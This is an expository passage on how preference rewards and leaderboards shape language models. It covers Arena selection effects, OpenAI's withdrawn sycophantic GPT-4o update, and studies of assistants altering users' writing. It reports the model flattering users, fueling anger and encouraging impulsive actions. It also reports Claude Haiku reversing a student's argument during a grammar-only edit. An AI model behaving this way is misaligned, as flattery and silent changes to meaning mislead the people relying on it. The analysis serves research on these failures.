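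Developers can also improve a published score by choosing among several models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that developers tested models privately on Arena without disclosing it and published only selected results, and that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. If 27 models were equally good and each score had a standard error of 5 points, the highest score would be about 10 points too high on average, purely by chance. If the models also differed in style, picking the top scorer would favor the style voters like best, without any further training.

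Arena's *FAQ* presents testing unreleased models under code names as a benefit because it lets the public influence which ones developers release. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until it receives enough new votes after release. These votes can remove the part of a model's advantage that came from luck, but not the part that came from choosing a style that voters like.

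### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed the use of memory, and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but in OpenAI's view, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company noted that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

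A simple calculation shows how a combined reward can produce this result. Suppose the main reward lowers the score of a flattering answer by 0.3 and the thumbs-up reward raises it by 0.4. If the thumbs-up reward has 20 percent of the total weight, flattery lowers the combined score by $0.8 \times 0.3 - 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.16$ points. At 50 percent, flattery raises the combined score by 0.05, so training now encourages it even though neither individual reward has changed. According to the earlier formulas, optimization can then amplify even this small advantage.

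The usual offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small live test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. The company gave more weight to the positive results and released the model. It later concluded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

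This is more direct evidence about preference signals than the Llama 4 case, because OpenAI itself identified a new reward as one of the causes. But several things changed at once, so it was not a controlled experiment, and OpenAI's assessment was preliminary. The failure was also mostly not one of coherence or relevance, since an answer can praise a bad plan clearly and coherently while staying close to the user's question. PRISM-X had found a similar link between further preference tuning and sycophancy.

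### When an assistant edits someone's writing

A vote or a thumbs-up records whether people like an answer, but people who ask for help with their own writing also want it to keep their meaning and voice. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, tested whether assistants do this. (Abdulhai also led the persona experiments.)

In one experiment, 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 55 of them to have access to GPT-4o mini, which they could use however they liked. Of these, 28 used it for little or none of the text, and their essays resembled those of the control group. The others relied on it heavily and felt that their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice. They were still about as satisfied with the result as people who had written alone, so a satisfaction rating would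 not have shown the loss of voice.

Heavy users' essays were also 68.9 percent more likely than the control group's to take no side, according to an LLM judge. Access to the model was randomly assigned, but participants chose how much to rely on it. People with weaker opinions may have been more willing to let it write the essay, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference the model caused.

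A second test, which avoids this problem, uses 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, and then revised using an expert's comments. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from revising the essay generally to correcting only its grammar. This let them compare each model's revision with the student's own.

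To measure changes in vocabulary, the researchers used the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the word frequencies of the first draft, $P$, and the revision, $Q$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

The score is zero when the two texts use every word equally often. The students' revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. For general revisions, Claude Haiku averaged 0.476, and many of GPT-5 mini's essays exceeded 0.7.

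The models also moved different writers toward the same style. When asked for general revisions, the models used 57 to 90 percent more adjectives and 40 to 60 percent fewer pronouns, while students changed the share of any part of speech by less than about 5 percent. When asked for only minimal edits, the models still used 40 to 87 percent more adjectives and 31 to 56 percent fewer pronouns. On a measure of meaning, the models' revisions shifted in a common direction, while the students' own changes were smaller and varied in direction.

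An edit can damage both meaning and coherence. A student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion. The new reason contradicts the student's view and doesn't support the conclusion. The sentence is still fluent, so a reader who hadn't seen the draft could easily miss the mistake.

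The results for the lighter edits are harder to interpret because many of the expert comments concerned claims and evidence, which conflicted with an instruction to fix only the grammar. This conflict doesn't explain all the results, because the shifts in emotional language were larger when the models received no comments.

The same researchers also studied real reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They chose about 9,000 papers, each with one review by a person and one that a detector classified as machine-written. Scores in the machine-written reviews were about a point higher on average and depended less on a paper's clarity and significance. Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers as the cause, but reviewers who use a model may also be more lenient or less interested in the work.

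### Similar style across 880,000 texts

The previously mentioned analysis of more than 880,000 texts, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, covered a wider range of writing. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) lists Reddit stories, news articles, academic papers, essays, social media posts and political speeches. Variation in writing style dropped sharply when ChatGPT appeared, and greater use of language models was associated with a continuing decline in complexity.

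The researchers also had language models edit texts by people who had completed a questionnaire about their personal traits. Those traits were harder to infer from the edited versions. That is direct evidence that editing removes signs of the individual writer, whereas the trends over time could partly reflect changes in who was writing or what they wrote about.

The study found that overall meaning was preserved, which seems to conflict with the results on student essays. But the two studies used different texts and measures, and may be detecting changes of different sizes. An edit can reverse one judgment while keeping the subject and most of the content. After such an edit, the self-driving car sentence would still be about the same costs and benefits, but its writer would object strongly to the change. Abdulhai and colleagues also compared models with students who had changed little,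 so even a moderate shift would stand out.

Neither study can show that RLHF caused its findings. The assistants that edited the student essays had been through pretraining, SFT, preference tuning and probably other reinforcement learning, and the researchers did not test earlier checkpoints. Reinhart and colleagues found a similar impersonal, noun-heavy style in Instruct models but not in base models, which suggests that the style comes from some stage of training after pretraining, but not which one. In the larger study, ChatGPT's release gave the public both a preference-tuned model and a free, easy way to generate text. A chatbot trained only by SFT might also have made people's writing more alike if as many people had used it.

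An experiment could separate the effects of the training stages by giving the 86 student drafts, with identical instructions, to the SFT and DPO checkpoints of an open model such as Tülu 3. If the DPO checkpoint removed more pronouns or reversed more conclusions, preference tuning would be the likely cause. If both checkpoints made these changes equally often, they would have come from an earlier stage.
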